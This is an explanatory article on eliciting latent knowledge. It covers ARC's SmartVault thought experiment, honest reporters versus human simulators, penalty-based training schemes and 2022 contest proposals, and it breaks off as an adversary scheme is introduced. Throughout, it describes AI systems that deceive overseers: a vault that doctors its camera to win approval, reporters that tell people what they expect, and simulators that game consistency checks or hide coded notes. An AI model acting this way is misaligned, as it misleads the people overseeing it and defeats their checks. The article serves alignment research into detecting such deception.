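# Training reporters and adversaries to reveal what an AI model knows but does not say

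## What is a reporter, and why might it say what people expect instead of what the model knows?

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has worked out about the world, including facts that its ordinary outputs leave out or contradict. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report in which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train a model to tell them about events that its cameras do not show. They explored training an extra component, a reporter, that reads the system's internal state and answers questions about what the system knows. Much later work has varied this approach. The main model is the system whose knowledge people want, which ARC calls the predictor.

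A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. How each step works depends on the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Training uses a loss, which is a score for how bad the network's outputs are on a set of examples. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by small amounts to lower the loss. Two networks can reach the same loss and still behave differently on inputs outside those examples. Developers can use regularisation to add a penalty to the loss, for instance on large weights, so that training favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

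A reporter can be a head, a probe or an adapter. A head, the form ARC used for its reporter, is an extra output branch that shares most of the main model's computation. A probe is a small classifier, often a single linear formula, that researchers train on activations to predict one property, such as whether a statement is true. An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers can switch on or off without changing the original weights.

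### The SmartVault

ARC set the problem in an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with a vast array of sensors and actuators. These are too intricate for the owner to operate by hand, so an AI system operates them. The system's main model takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, then predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for action sequences whose predicted footage would be rated highly.

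Some sequences rate well without keeping the diamond safe. The vault might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the real one has gone. In Astral Codex Ten's retelling, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. In each case, the owner sees a diamond and approves. Christiano and colleagues favour adding more cameras, which would help for a while. But they doubt that extra sensors would hold up against a sufficiently sophisticated planner, and they dislike the idea of an owner having to keep adding sensors to guard the diamond against the owner's own security system.

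The main model has information that the owner lacks. To correctly predict the footage for a plan that ends with a doctored camera, it had to compute somewhere that the camera would stop showing the room. Its activations reflect the tampering even though the predicted video does not. If the owner could ask whether the diamond is still on its pedestal and get an answer drawn from that computation, the search could reject the plan without anyone needing to understand how the trick worked.

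Christiano and colleagues picture the main model as working in two stages: it infers what is happening, then turns the result into video. The reporter is a second head that branches off after the first stage and takes a question as an additional input. An appendix gives an example using a variational autoencoder, a kind of network that summarises a situation as a list of numbers, $z$. The main model makes one estimate of $z$ from the early footage and the actions, and another after it has also seen the later footage. Training pushes the two estimates together and requires $z$ to be good enough to predict the later video. The reporter receives only the question and $z$. A person who has watched all the footage then marks its answer, giving a good answer zero loss and a bad one a positive loss.

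People can't grade answers about tampering they can't detect, so the baseline scheme trains the reporter only on cases where people are sure what happened. In these cases, a weak AI runs the vault, its plans are simple, and any tampering it tries is obvious. The hope is that a reporter trained this way will still answer honestly when a much stronger system makes the plans. There is some reason to expect this, because the main model has already computed what is happening in the scene, and reading the answer from that computation seems like the natural way for the reporter to get the labels right.

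### Two ways to get every label right

To show how the hope can fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the main model reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram whose nodes stand for facts (where the diamond is, what the voltage on some wire is) and whose arrows show which facts depend on which, with probabilities attached. Given the early footage and the actions, the main model computes probabilities for all the other nodes, including the later footage. The people who label the data also have a Bayes net, with different nodes. They watch the whole video, infer what probably happened, and answer each question from the relevant nodes in their own net.

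One possible reporter, the direct translator, translates the main model's knowledge into the terms a person uses. Suppose the main model has a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while a person has a single node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "out of the country". The reporter searches the points for the diamond and sets the person's node to match.

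The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the main model. It reasons about them as the person would and gives the answer the person would have reached after watching the video. The direct translator instead answers with what the person should believe.

| Is the diamond in the room? | Label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is, and the camera shows it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
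| A robber takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| Clumsy tampering, obvious on the footage | No | No | No |
| Skilled tampering, footage looks normal | None | No | Yes |

The report also works the contrast out in a toy universe, Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The main model knows the rules and holds a probability $p(c)$ for each possible history $c$ of the whole grid, given the observations so far. People see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain those counts with a short list of familiar objects. Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a certain object is at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern that makes up the object and computes

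$$\sum_c p(c)\,[\text{the pattern is there in } c]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The human simulator computes

$$\sum_c p(c)\sum_h q(h \mid \text{counts in } c)\,[\text{the object is there in } h]$$

where $q$ is the probability that people would give to a history of objects $h$ after seeing the counts. In the human simulator's sum, the main model's knowledge matters only through the counts it predicts. Anything it knows about the grid that leaves the counts unchanged drops out of the answer.

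### What a wrong label does

On the easy cases, with no labelling errors, both reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss. The labels therefore don't determine which one gradient descent will produce. Astral Codex Ten compares the outcome to a coin flip, which is fair if we consider only the labels, although a real training process will have its own biases.

A single labelling mistake breaks the tie in favour of the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter. Suppose that in one of a million videos, a labeller mistakes a fake for the real diamond. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and training penalises it. The human simulator repeats the labeller's mistake and receives no penalty. Because people produced the labels, the most accurate available way to predict them is to simulate people.

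Christiano and colleagues reason that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, labelling errors are tolerable at a rate well below one in 10,000. If training takes a billion examples, the rate may have to be close to one in a billion, which they think is still achievable. Developers could penalise only those answers that a person confidently judges to be worse than some alternative, train an AI critic to point out how the labeller might be wrong, and recheck the few examples that influence the reporter most. They also expect that a training method that already favours the direct translator would tolerate some errors, so they set the problem of data quality aside. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described much the same failure earlier, put more weight on the errors.

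Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later turned both halves of the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their example is a model that judges whether code is correct and is trained on a human engineer's verdicts. They call an agent robustly capable if it picks the best-scoring answers under every change in its circumstances. If the engineer's mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn, every robustly capable agent simulates the engineer. Random mistakes do less harm, because an agent cannot predict them and honest answers may still score best on average.

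Their other theorem covers an engineer who never errs in training but would err on some code outside it, such as code with faults too subtle for a person to spot. It applies only to training methods that are indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that they have no preference between two agents that both score perfectly. With such an engineer, these methods may produce the simulator, but the theorem does not establish how often this would happen. Reading activations does not help ARC's baseline avoid this problem, because its loss depends only on the reporter's answers. Avoiding the simulator requires something else, such as a penalty on how the reporter computes its answer.

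### When does a model "know" something?

The whole problem leans on the word "know", and Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of it. They do not expect one until somebody solves the problem. In the meantime they work with a list of informal criteria. Suppose that a reporter gives answer A to a question about some thing Z, when answer B would have been better. The case that the model knew better is strong if all of the following hold:

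- The question is plainly about something in the outside world, and it means the same in this case as it did in training.
- A and B are very different answers, further apart than any vagueness in the question could explain.
- Z has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The model understands how people use the relevant words, well enough to predict what they would say about hypothetical cases, and it answers correctly wherever people can work out Z for themselves.
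- Z matters to the model's own task, so that the best output depends on it.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks Z, and the model does better at its task because of that.
- In the case at hand, that same feature gives the model a much lower loss in the real world, where B is right, than it would have if A were right.

The doctored camera example meets the criteria for saying that the model knows something. Whether the diamond is in the room is a clear question with two very different answers, and the model's prediction was right because part of its computation tracked the theft. A model can know something without meeting these criteria, and the report offers no way to test them on an arbitrary network. They are useful for picking out cases where nobody would seriously dispute that the model knew.

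The report deliberately limits itself to such cases. In one of its examples, a model describes the world in terms of physical fields and may have no single object in its computation that corresponds to a chair. If someone asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago, the model should still answer yes. But if somebody swapped the chair for a lookalike at 7:05, the answer "it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it" is clearly wrong. The report sets aside puzzles about how many parts one can replace before a chair becomes a different chair.

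What a model "knows" can also be wrong. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the most probable value according to the agent's own model of the world, and a truthful answer as the correct one. A football referee who trusts a linesman with a 99% record, and so repeats one of his rare mistakes, is honest but not truthful. Likewise, a reporter can perfectly translate a main model's mistaken beliefs. This makes it harder to score reporters against the facts, although Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for agents that are capable enough and have enough information.

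### The builder and the breaker

The ARC report's method is a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a scheme for training the reporter. The breaker describes a possible situation in which the scheme might fail, including how the main model thinks. The builder says which reporter training should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead. The builder can still argue that this counterexample contradicts itself or is implausible on closer inspection. If it holds up, the scheme has failed and the builder needs a new one. One good counterexample is enough, even an unlikely one, because the aim is a scheme that works however the main model thinks.

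After the baseline fails, the builder tries to get better labels. A trusted operator could run the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the result. The operator knows about the trick, so a reporter that imitates the observers will get some answers wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates people better. If people could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera, this reporter checks for all of them and catches whatever the operator did. It still misses an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

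The builder then uses AI assistants to teach people such facts. The breaker answers that gradient descent may need less compute to acquire knowledge than anything resembling science does. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold could take much less compute than training one that also explains why they fold that way. With a similar computing budget, the main model might therefore still know things that people and their assistants don't understand.

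The builder then proposes that people adopt whichever Bayes net best predicts the footage and use it for labeling. But the best net may have no node for "diamond" or "robber", so someone using it could predict every pixel and still have no idea how to answer the question.

### Mismatched concepts

The report calls the problem in this last reply ontology mismatch, meaning that the main model and the people questioning it use different concepts to describe the world. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The standard example is from physics, where people think in terms of solid objects and the model thinks in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues found that example useful but didn't consider it likely. They worried more about messy mismatches, where the model's reasoning is neither higher-level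 nor lower-level than ours and can't be described briefly in any human language. They were unsure how much of the remaining difficulty comes from ontology mismatch, and guessed anywhere from 5% to 50%.

Honest answers are harder to define, as well as harder to train, when an agent and its developers model the world with different variables. Friedl and colleagues assume in their theorems that the two share one set of variables. They ask what an honest answer could be when a question concerns something with no counterpart in the agent's model of the world.

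Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when translation between two agents must be possible. The agents make identical predictions about some observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variables account for all the dependence between the observations, a condition called mediation. One agent can be certain that its own variable is a function of the other's, whatever the other's turns out to be, exactly when its own variable also satisfies redundancy, meaning that each observation is enough to determine it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium satisfies both conditions when the observations are distant chunks of the gas. Every chunk has the same temperature, and once you know it, observing one chunk gives you no more information about another. The theorem allows small departures from both conditions.

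This guarantee is hard to apply to the SmartVault. If a thief can doctor the camera without leaving a trace, the footage no longer determines where the diamond is, so redundancy fails for the footage. Proving that a translation exists also doesn't show that gradient descent will find it. Wentworth and Lorell themselves note that concepts seem to line up in practice far more often than theory can guarantee: babies learn words from a handful of examples, and researchers find apparent representations of human concepts inside neural networks.

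### Why a scheme that fails on paper may still work

The breaker's stories describe what could happen, without predicting that it will. The essay *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* illustrates this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Such a system may or may not end up manipulating its own reward signal, but the signal alone cannot rule this out. Feedback that fits the behaviour people want also fits an accurate model of the process that produces the feedback, and the human simulator is one example of this.

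A reader commented under the essay that researchers who drop a simple scheme at the first conceivable failure may end up with contorted alternatives to something that would have worked. The reader argued that the concept a network learns depends on the details of its training data and starting point, which experiments can study. The essay's author answered that the builder is free to make that argument. A possible failure is a reason to run the experiment, so the objection still matters for choosing which scheme to try next, though it matters less for deciding whether to trust a reporter about plans that nobody can check.

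Christiano and colleagues aimed at the worst case because they feared that a method that works on AI of human ability could break down soon after AI passes that level, with little warning, and because they could test many schemes on paper in the time it takes to build one. They did not claim that the simple schemes would fail on real networks, and they acknowledged that even the baseline might generalise honestly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which still frames the problem as direct translator versus human simulator, cites evidence that language models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that probes find directions in the activations that track truth. Such findings make it more likely that a reporter would have something simple to read, but they leave open whether training will produce a reporter that reads it.

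The report also describes an approach for developers who have a powerful AI and little time to prepare. They would train many reporters, with different penalties and different sources of labels, and treat a plan as suspect if any one of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails on unfamiliar cases will most likely fail by repeating what a person would have said, so a single report of tampering should be taken seriously even if the other reporters disagree. This reasoning fails if developers train the reporters to be alarming or to disagree for the sake of variety. According to the report, such a collection could plausibly cope with mismatched concepts in practice, but it would almost certainly break down for models large enough to run optimisation processes of their own inside their computation.

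## Can a penalty on the reporter make honesty the easiest way to answer?

When the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, choosing between them requires a criterion other than their answers. Christiano and colleagues tried adding a penalty based on how the reporter works, such as its number of parameters or how long it takes to answer. They hoped that answering honestly would incur a smaller penalty than simulating a person.

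With a penalty, training minimises

$$L(r) + \lambda R(r)$$

where $L(r)$ is the question-answering loss of a reporter $r$, $R(r)$ is the penalty, and $\lambda$ is a number that sets how much the penalty counts. The pseudocode in the ARC report sets $\lambda$ to 0.1 and tries a different $R$ for each proposal. If $T$ is the direct translator and $S$ is the human simulator, the translator has the lower total when

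$$\lambda\,[R(S) - R(T)] > L(T) - L(S).$$

If the labels contain no errors, the right-hand side is zero, so the translator wins whenever its penalty is smaller, by any amount and for any positive $\lambda$. Labelling errors raise the translator's loss, and the difference in penalties has to be big enough to offset that increase. A larger $\lambda$ leaves more room for errors, but if it is too large, training will give up correct answers to reduce the penalty. For example, it could favor a reporter that answers "yes" to everything, since such a reporter is very small and very fast.

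Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not rule out this approach, because a penalty makes training favor one reporter over another that scores equally well. It remains to be shown that the penalty is heavier for the human simulator than for the honest reporter, regardless of how the main model works internally.

### Preferring the simpler reporter

The human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, including every concept and how they relate, while the direct translator needs only a recipe for finding each concept in the main model. This suggests penalising the reporter's complexity. The pseudocode measures complexity as the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, though Christiano and colleagues expect other measures to fail in the same way as this one.

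Developers could make the penalty favor honesty more strongly by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. A translator for that question needs to locate only a few concepts, while a simulator still needs most of the human model to answer it well. If the single-question reporter proved trustworthy, developers could require a general reporter to agree with it.

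A penalty on the reporter's size can fail to favor honesty because the translator's size depends on the main model, while the simulator's depends only on people. Suppose the main model represents a room in terms of low-level physics, and someone asks how many people are in it. The translator has to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules, and eventually to people. Each extra layer makes the translator more complex but doesn't change the simulator.

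The Game of Life version makes this comparison more exact. To recognise an object, the translator must store a description of its pattern of cells, whose length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores rules about how objects behave, such as "moves diagonally at speed 1", and the descriptions of these rules grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is simpler than the translator. Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but they think translation could already be quite complex for existing neural networks.

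The simulator may also need almost no extra computation to model people. A main model that predicts scenes with people in them needs a model of people, and a reporter that shares its computation can reuse that model. Christiano and colleagues consider this almost inevitable if the two are trained together. A main model might have one neuron that tracks whether there is a diamond and another that tracks whether a person would think there is. A reporter could read either neuron just as easily, so a preference for simple reporters would not favor the honest reporter over the simulator.

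### Preferring the faster reporter

Another option is to penalise computation time. The simulator must work through a person's reasoning to answer even one question, whereas the translator can reuse reasoning that the main model has already done. Developers would calculate the running time from the reporter's architecture instead of measuring it, because gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters.

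The obvious counterexample is again a very large main model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the simulator always needs 1,000,000 operations to answer a question, and the translator needs 10 operations for each variable in the main model.

| Variables in the main model | Simulator's operations | Translator's operations | Preferred reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | Direct translator |
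| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | Human simulator |

The preference flips at 100,000 variables. Increasing $\lambda$ doesn't move this point, since it multiplies both penalties by the same amount.

Christiano and colleagues did not think this settled the matter, because the amount of computation the simulator uses need not be fixed. Working out what happened from a video can be extremely hard, and a simulator that computes for longer may get more answers right. If the training questions forced the simulator to use a billion operations, the flip in the example would happen at 100 million variables. If the questions became harder as the main model grew, the flip might never happen.

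This depends on finding questions that are hard to answer from the footage but easy to answer from the main model's computation. People would also need to know the correct answers in order to label the questions. An encrypted message is very hard to read without the key, but if the main model can't read it either, neither reporter can answer questions about it, so such questions wouldn't help. The direct translator also has to save the simulator more time than any other shortcut would, or training may favour another shortcut instead. Even so, Christiano and colleagues wrote that this counterexample left "much more hope" than the earlier ones.

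*Musings on the Speed Prior*, a 2022 essay, is more sceptical. A speed prior is a preference for fast programs over slow ones, and the essay points out that a strong enough preference produces a lookup table, which stores the training answers and is useless for anything new. To avoid this, developers must also penalise complexity. That brings back the earlier problem, because the translator can be so much more complex than the simulator that its speed advantage no longer matters. The essay reports many extra terms that help the translator more than the simulator, but none that worked without a complexity penalty.

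Favouring speed can also harm generalisation in less extreme cases. The essay gives the example of a model that learns how spheres bounce inside a cube. If the spheres mostly hit their near neighbours during training, the fastest program checks only for nearby collisions, and it fails once the spheres mix. The simplest program applies one rule to any two spheres, so it keeps working. More varied training data would help.

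The essay also considers penalising the number of logic gates in a circuit. This limits size and computation together, so the balance between speed and simplicity is fixed and doesn't need tuning. The author knew of no reason why this balance would favour the translator, and no strong reason why it wouldn't. He expected a bias towards speed to make AI systems safer on the whole, with a reasonable chance of making them less capable.

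### Reading from early in the computation

The main model computes its predicted footage last. The human simulator needs that footage, while the translator can read the facts from an earlier stage. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond, and the screen rips long afterwards. The translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the main model has computed the theft. The simulator can't do so until the main model has also computed the rip, because its answer depends on whether people will eventually see a clue.

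Christiano and colleagues therefore propose penalising the reporter for reading results that come late in the computation. Developers could attach a reporter to every layer of the network and prefer the ones attached earliest. Their pseudocode uses the variational autoencoder, which produces its summary of the situation, $z$, by transforming random noise. The reporter receives the noise in place of $z$, along with the early footage and the actions, and has to recompute whatever parts of $z$ it needs. A penalty on computation time is then larger when the reporter uses late results, because it has to run all the steps before them. The penalty also discourages the reporter from starting with the raw inputs and repeating the main model's work.

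A penalty on computation time fails when the reporter can tell what people will believe before it can tell what is true. Suppose a competent robber tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. At the moment of tampering, the main model has not yet computed whether the theft happens, but it is already clear that people will see a diamond. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it has established either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think it is. This shortcut gives correct answers in training, where people are right about what happened, but it would also report that the diamond is safe when the robber has taken it.

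A related proposal penalises the number of activations that the reporter reads, and how it fails depends on who picks them:

- If the reporter picks, a small set of activations may be enough to determine what people will believe and too small to determine what is true.
- Developers could instead fix a set of activations for each question, but the main model may not keep the relevant fact in a fixed place. It might store a list of sentences in an order that depends on what it noticed first.
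- Developers could also give many reporters random sets, hoping that some sets contain enough for translation and too little for simulation. If simulation needs far fewer activations, nearly every set that allows translation will also allow simulation.

### Preferring a reporter that fits only one main model

A direct translator is specific to one main model. It might check for a diamond by testing whether variables 38 and 187 in that model are equal. In a different main model, those variables would mean something else and the translator would produce nonsense. The human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it would work equally well with any main model that represented these in the same way. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of main models it works with.

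Nobody can count all those models, so the pseudocode estimates how easy it is to find one. Let $\theta$ be the main model's parameters and let $C(\theta, r)$ measure how implausible the reporter's answers look to a person who sees the footage that the main model predicts. The penalty is

$$R(r) = \big[C(\theta, r) + \|\theta\|^2\big] - \min_{\theta'}\big[C(\theta', r) + \|\theta'\|^2\big] + \|r\|^2$$

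where the squared terms measure complexity and $\theta'$ ranges over alternative main models. If a very simple alternative also gives plausible answers through this reporter, the minimum is small and the penalty is large. If only something as complex as the real main model will do, the first two terms cancel and the reporter pays only for its own complexity. The reasoning is that a good translator reveals a lot about the model it translates. Its parameters do two jobs, and the penalty gives it credit for both.

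This only works if the plausibility test is demanding. If a person only checks individual answers, the simplest alternative is a main model that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will ever happen. To rule out that model, the test has to cover conditional probabilities, such as how likely the diamond is to be missing if someone has broken into the vault.

A human simulator can get the same credit by adding an identity check. It stores a copy of the main model and, before answering, compares a few randomly chosen parts of the copy with the model it is given. If they match, it simulates a person as before. If they differ, it outputs nonsense, so it now works with only one main model. The check takes little time. The copy takes up parameters, which gives the translator an advantage if the main model is complicated. But a main model can be enormous and still be simple to describe,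 like a simulation of many atoms that all obey the same few laws. Such a model takes little space to store and may still be hard to translate.

With this particular formula, the simulator doesn't even need to store a copy of the main model. It can store just the model's total complexity, $\|\theta\|^2$, and output nonsense for any simpler model. The search for a simple alternative then finds nothing, and the simulator gets full credit.

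Christiano and colleagues raise a possible defense of the proposal. A main model that predicts scenes with people in them has to describe those people, including their psychology, so it can't be as simple as a few laws of physics. They doubt that this saves the proposal, because the simulator's own model of people already accounts for that part of the description, but they leave the question open.

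### Comparing answers across many inputs

A human simulator gives the most believable answer for each video separately. People might detect it by comparing its answers across videos. If two situations are nearly identical and the reporter describes tampering only in the one where the tampering is visible, the reporter may be reporting what people can see. The pseudocode collects the reporter's answers to a set of questions over many inputs, and a person then judges how plausible the overall pattern is.

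Christiano and colleagues describe a case where the pattern reveals the simulator. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, and the vault may tamper with the camera so that everything looks fine. Some plans have a feature, $X$, that looks harmless but is the first step in corrupting the camera. $X$ might be repeatedly accessing one location in memory. When $X$ is present, the main model correctly predicts a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the robber. People can notice $X$ but do not know what it does, so they put both chances at 1%.

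The diamond will appear safe about half the time when $X$ is present. The simulator takes this figure from the main model and then explains the footage as a person would, treating tampering and a successful defence as equally likely.

| When $X$ is present | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Chance that the diamond is safe | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of both, if they were independent | 0.5% | 6% |
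| Chance of both, as reported | 0.5% | At most 0.5% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and a safe diamond almost never occur together. This pattern comes from how people reason, not from how the vault works. Either one would explain why a person sees a diamond, so once they accept one, the other seems unlikely. A checker can recognise the pattern without understanding what $X$ does.

Consistency checks could also strengthen the penalty on computation time, because a dishonest reporter would have to consider other inputs to keep its answers consistent, without knowing which ones the checker will pick. Christiano and colleagues compare this to questioning two witnesses separately. In complexity theory, two cooperating witnesses who cannot communicate can convince a weak checker of many more truths than one witness can, because false stories are hard to coordinate.

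The breaker responds with a simulator that adjusts its answers to pass the checks. The simulator starts with what a person would say, looks for pairs of answers that would show a suspicious correlation, and shifts them the other way. Choosing the direction requires information about where people's expectations about the footage are wrong. Getting this information by running the main model many times would take a lot of compute, and honesty might then take less. But a model of intermediate size might be enough. If the human model has size $N$ and the main model has size $10^{12}N$, a model of size $2N$ could reveal many human errors with a tiny fraction of the compute needed for translation.

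Christiano and colleagues suspect that there will always be a dishonest way to pass the checks. They reason that if there weren't, consistency alone would establish the truth, but people usually also rely on simplicity to choose between consistent stories. It is less certain whether a reporter can pass the checks dishonestly with ease, and they describe their argument as "very far from watertight".

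### Four ideas from the 2022 contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. ARC then described new counterexamples to the winning proposals. The largest group of winners proposed rewarding reporters whose answers help another AI model with some task. Other entrants proposed penalties computed by a second trained model, such as one that learns to predict human beliefs from the reporter's activations.

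When a safe diamond and a hacked camera produce identical footage, only the direct translator's answers differ between the two cases. Several entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change readily with the main model's internal state or are hard to predict. A simulator can earn this reward by using the main model's activations as random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would think possible after seeing the footage. Its answers then vary with the internal state but carry no information about what happened. The best proposals of this kind received honourable mentions.

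**Continuity.** Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes only slightly. For example, a thief might commit a series of robberies, each time covering the camera with a picture of the diamond. Putting up the picture takes one second in the first robbery, and the time halves with each robbery after that. By the tenth, the picture goes up between two frames, so nobody watching could notice. The translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth robberies, but the simulator says the diamond is gone in the first nine and safe in the tenth.

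To use this difference, developers need to know when two situations are close. Marks's idea could measure this by comparing the main model's activations, but ARC objects that similar activations may represent very different situations. If the main model describes the world in sentences, adding the word "not" may barely change the activations even though the sentence now describes a very different situation. The honest reporter should then change its answer abruptly, which the penalty would discourage. Training the main model to use a smoother representation may not help, because small differences in the world itself can lead to very different outcomes. For example, a slight difference in a ball's momentum can decide which side of an obstacle it ends up on a few seconds later.

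**Causal interventions.** Abram Demski proposed using the reporter to change the main model's state. Developers choose a question and a different answer from the one the reporter gave, such as "the diamond has gone" when the reporter had said the diamond was there. They search for the smallest change to the main model's state that makes the reporter give the new answer, then rerun the rest of the main model's computation. Without being told what has changed, the reporter answers other questions about the altered state, and people judge whether its answers make sense together. With a direct translator, the change should affect the main model's record of the diamond, and the consequences should follow. With a simulator, the smallest change might just edit the predicted footage, which is less likely to leave a believable account of everything else.

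Demski found a counterexample himself and describes it in *ELK Thought Dump*. The reporter can reserve one part of the main model's state for notes. When developers ask for a state in which the diamond is gone, the only change is a coded note in that part, meaning "the diamond is gone". The reporter later reads the note and simulates a person who believes it. ARC adds that writing a note may be a much smaller change than altering the main model's actual account of the diamond, so a search for the smallest change would produce the note.

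Demski pointed out that a reporter like this would look suspicious, because it would consult the same place whatever the question, and he asked whether developers could penalise that. A reporter could avoid such a penalty by storing its notes in different places. ARC also objects that developers may have no clean way to make the change. If each answer depends on facts scattered across the main model, in places that vary with the input, developers can't alter one answer without also changing unrelated facts.

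**A sequence of reporters.** Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas won prizes for proposals that start with a weak main model. For a simple enough main model, translation may be easier than simulating a person, so the first reporter should be honest. Developers then train a series of slightly stronger main models, $M_1, M_2, \dots, M_N$, with a reporter $R_k$ for each. They penalise the difference between $R_k$ and $R_{k+1}$ instead of the complexity of each reporter. Switching from translation to simulation always requires a change of some minimum size, because the reporter has to add a model of human reasoning. If each new main model is similar enough to the last, updating the translator should require a smaller change than that.

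This matches a common hope among machine learning researchers that systems trained to be honest early on will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep them that way. ARC objects that a main model can acquire a new way of making predictions. In the Game of Life, it might first track gliders, which are small patterns that move across the grid, and later learn to track individual cells. Its predictions can change gradually, since it can average the two methods and slowly give more weight to the new one. The translator can't change gradually, because it needs a whole new dictionary for the cells as soon as the main model uses them at all, and adding a human simulator for that part may be simpler. The likely result is a mixed reporter that is honest about what the main model represents in the old way and says what people would believe about the rest.

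### What ARC still hoped for

The breaker defeated all of these penalties, but Christiano and colleagues became more hopeful about the general approach. They had initially thought the core of the problem was finding any loss that prefers the direct translator. After working through the penalties, they thought several could handle the simplest version of the counterexample, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

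Christiano and colleagues were particularly optimistic about the penalties on computation time and on reading late results, especially together with consistency checks. Even where these fail to make a reporter honest, they may force it to learn how to translate. In the case of the competent robber, for example, a reporter that takes the shortcut of stopping when it knows either what is true or what people will believe still needs a way to work out what is true. If developers could isolate that part, they could keep it and discard the shortcut. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people, with AI help, learn the ingredients of a high-scoring reporter in a form they can use themselves, so that they can tell the translation apart from the tricks. The researchers thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for this to work.

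They also thought that penalizing reporters that work with many main models was promising when the reporter is much simpler than the main model, which they considered the typical case. A simulator then has to store a lot of information to imitate the translator's dependence on one main model. But a simulator could get around the penalty by storing only the main model's total complexity, so developers would need to repair the formula before relying on it.

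They were most excited about studying why a reporter's answers are consistent. Suppose people expect that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven. A direct translator's answers fit this expectation because something in the main model connects the two facts, perhaps a strong weight between two neurons. A simulator's answers fit because it searches for a story that people would find consistent. A training method that could distinguish these reasons could penalise the simulator even when its answers were perfect.

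Christiano and colleagues could not say exactly what a "reason" was. A later post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, treats this as a separate research problem. For something as complex as a physical simulation, ARC did not expect to prove from the weights that diamonds tend to stay where they are. It expected a weaker kind of explanation to be possible, based on reasoning that new information could overturn, but did not yet have an adequate definition of one.

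Christiano and colleagues recommended a varied collection of reporters when time is short. At a minimum, they would try the time penalty on a reporter that starts from the random noise, and a combination of penalties on complexity, computation time and fitting many main models. They had no general method for producing the consistency checks or hard training questions that these penalties need, and expected highly skilled labellers to invent them case by case.

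## Can an adversary that predicts human beliefs or sensor readings rule out the dishonest reporter?

Several entrants in the 2022 contest proposed training a second network, the adversary, to predict, from the reporter's computation, what people will see and what they will conclude from it. Training would penalise the reporter whenever the adversary succeeded. A human simulator has to work out both things, so the information must be present somewhere in its computation. An honest reporter doesn't need a model of people, so it should incur a smaller penalty.

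The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, favoured schemes of this general type. ARC suspected that better data would not be enough and that the loss would need a term that depends on the model's structure as well as its behaviour. The announcement also listed nine features of a hypothetical world that had defeated earlier schemes, and asked for schemes that worked when all nine held at once. Among these features, people's model of the world can be arbitrarily simpler than the main model's, and simulating people can take arbitrarily less computation than translating. A penalty that makes simulation ten or a thousand times harder would therefore still fail ARC's test.

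### The two-player objective

Let $E(a, r)$ be the error of an adversary $a$ when it uses information from a reporter $r$ to predict something about people's beliefs or about the footage. Training minimises

$$L(r) - \mu \min_a E(a, r)$$

where $L(r)$ is again the question-answering loss and $\mu$ sets how much the adversary counts. The second term is the lowest error that any adversary can reach. When even the best adversary does badly, the total goes down, so training favours reporters that give adversaries little to work with. If the labels contain no errors, the direct translator beats the human simulator whenever the best adversary does worse against the translator.

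In practice, the two networks take turns. When the adversary reads the reporter's activations, one round of training could go as follows:

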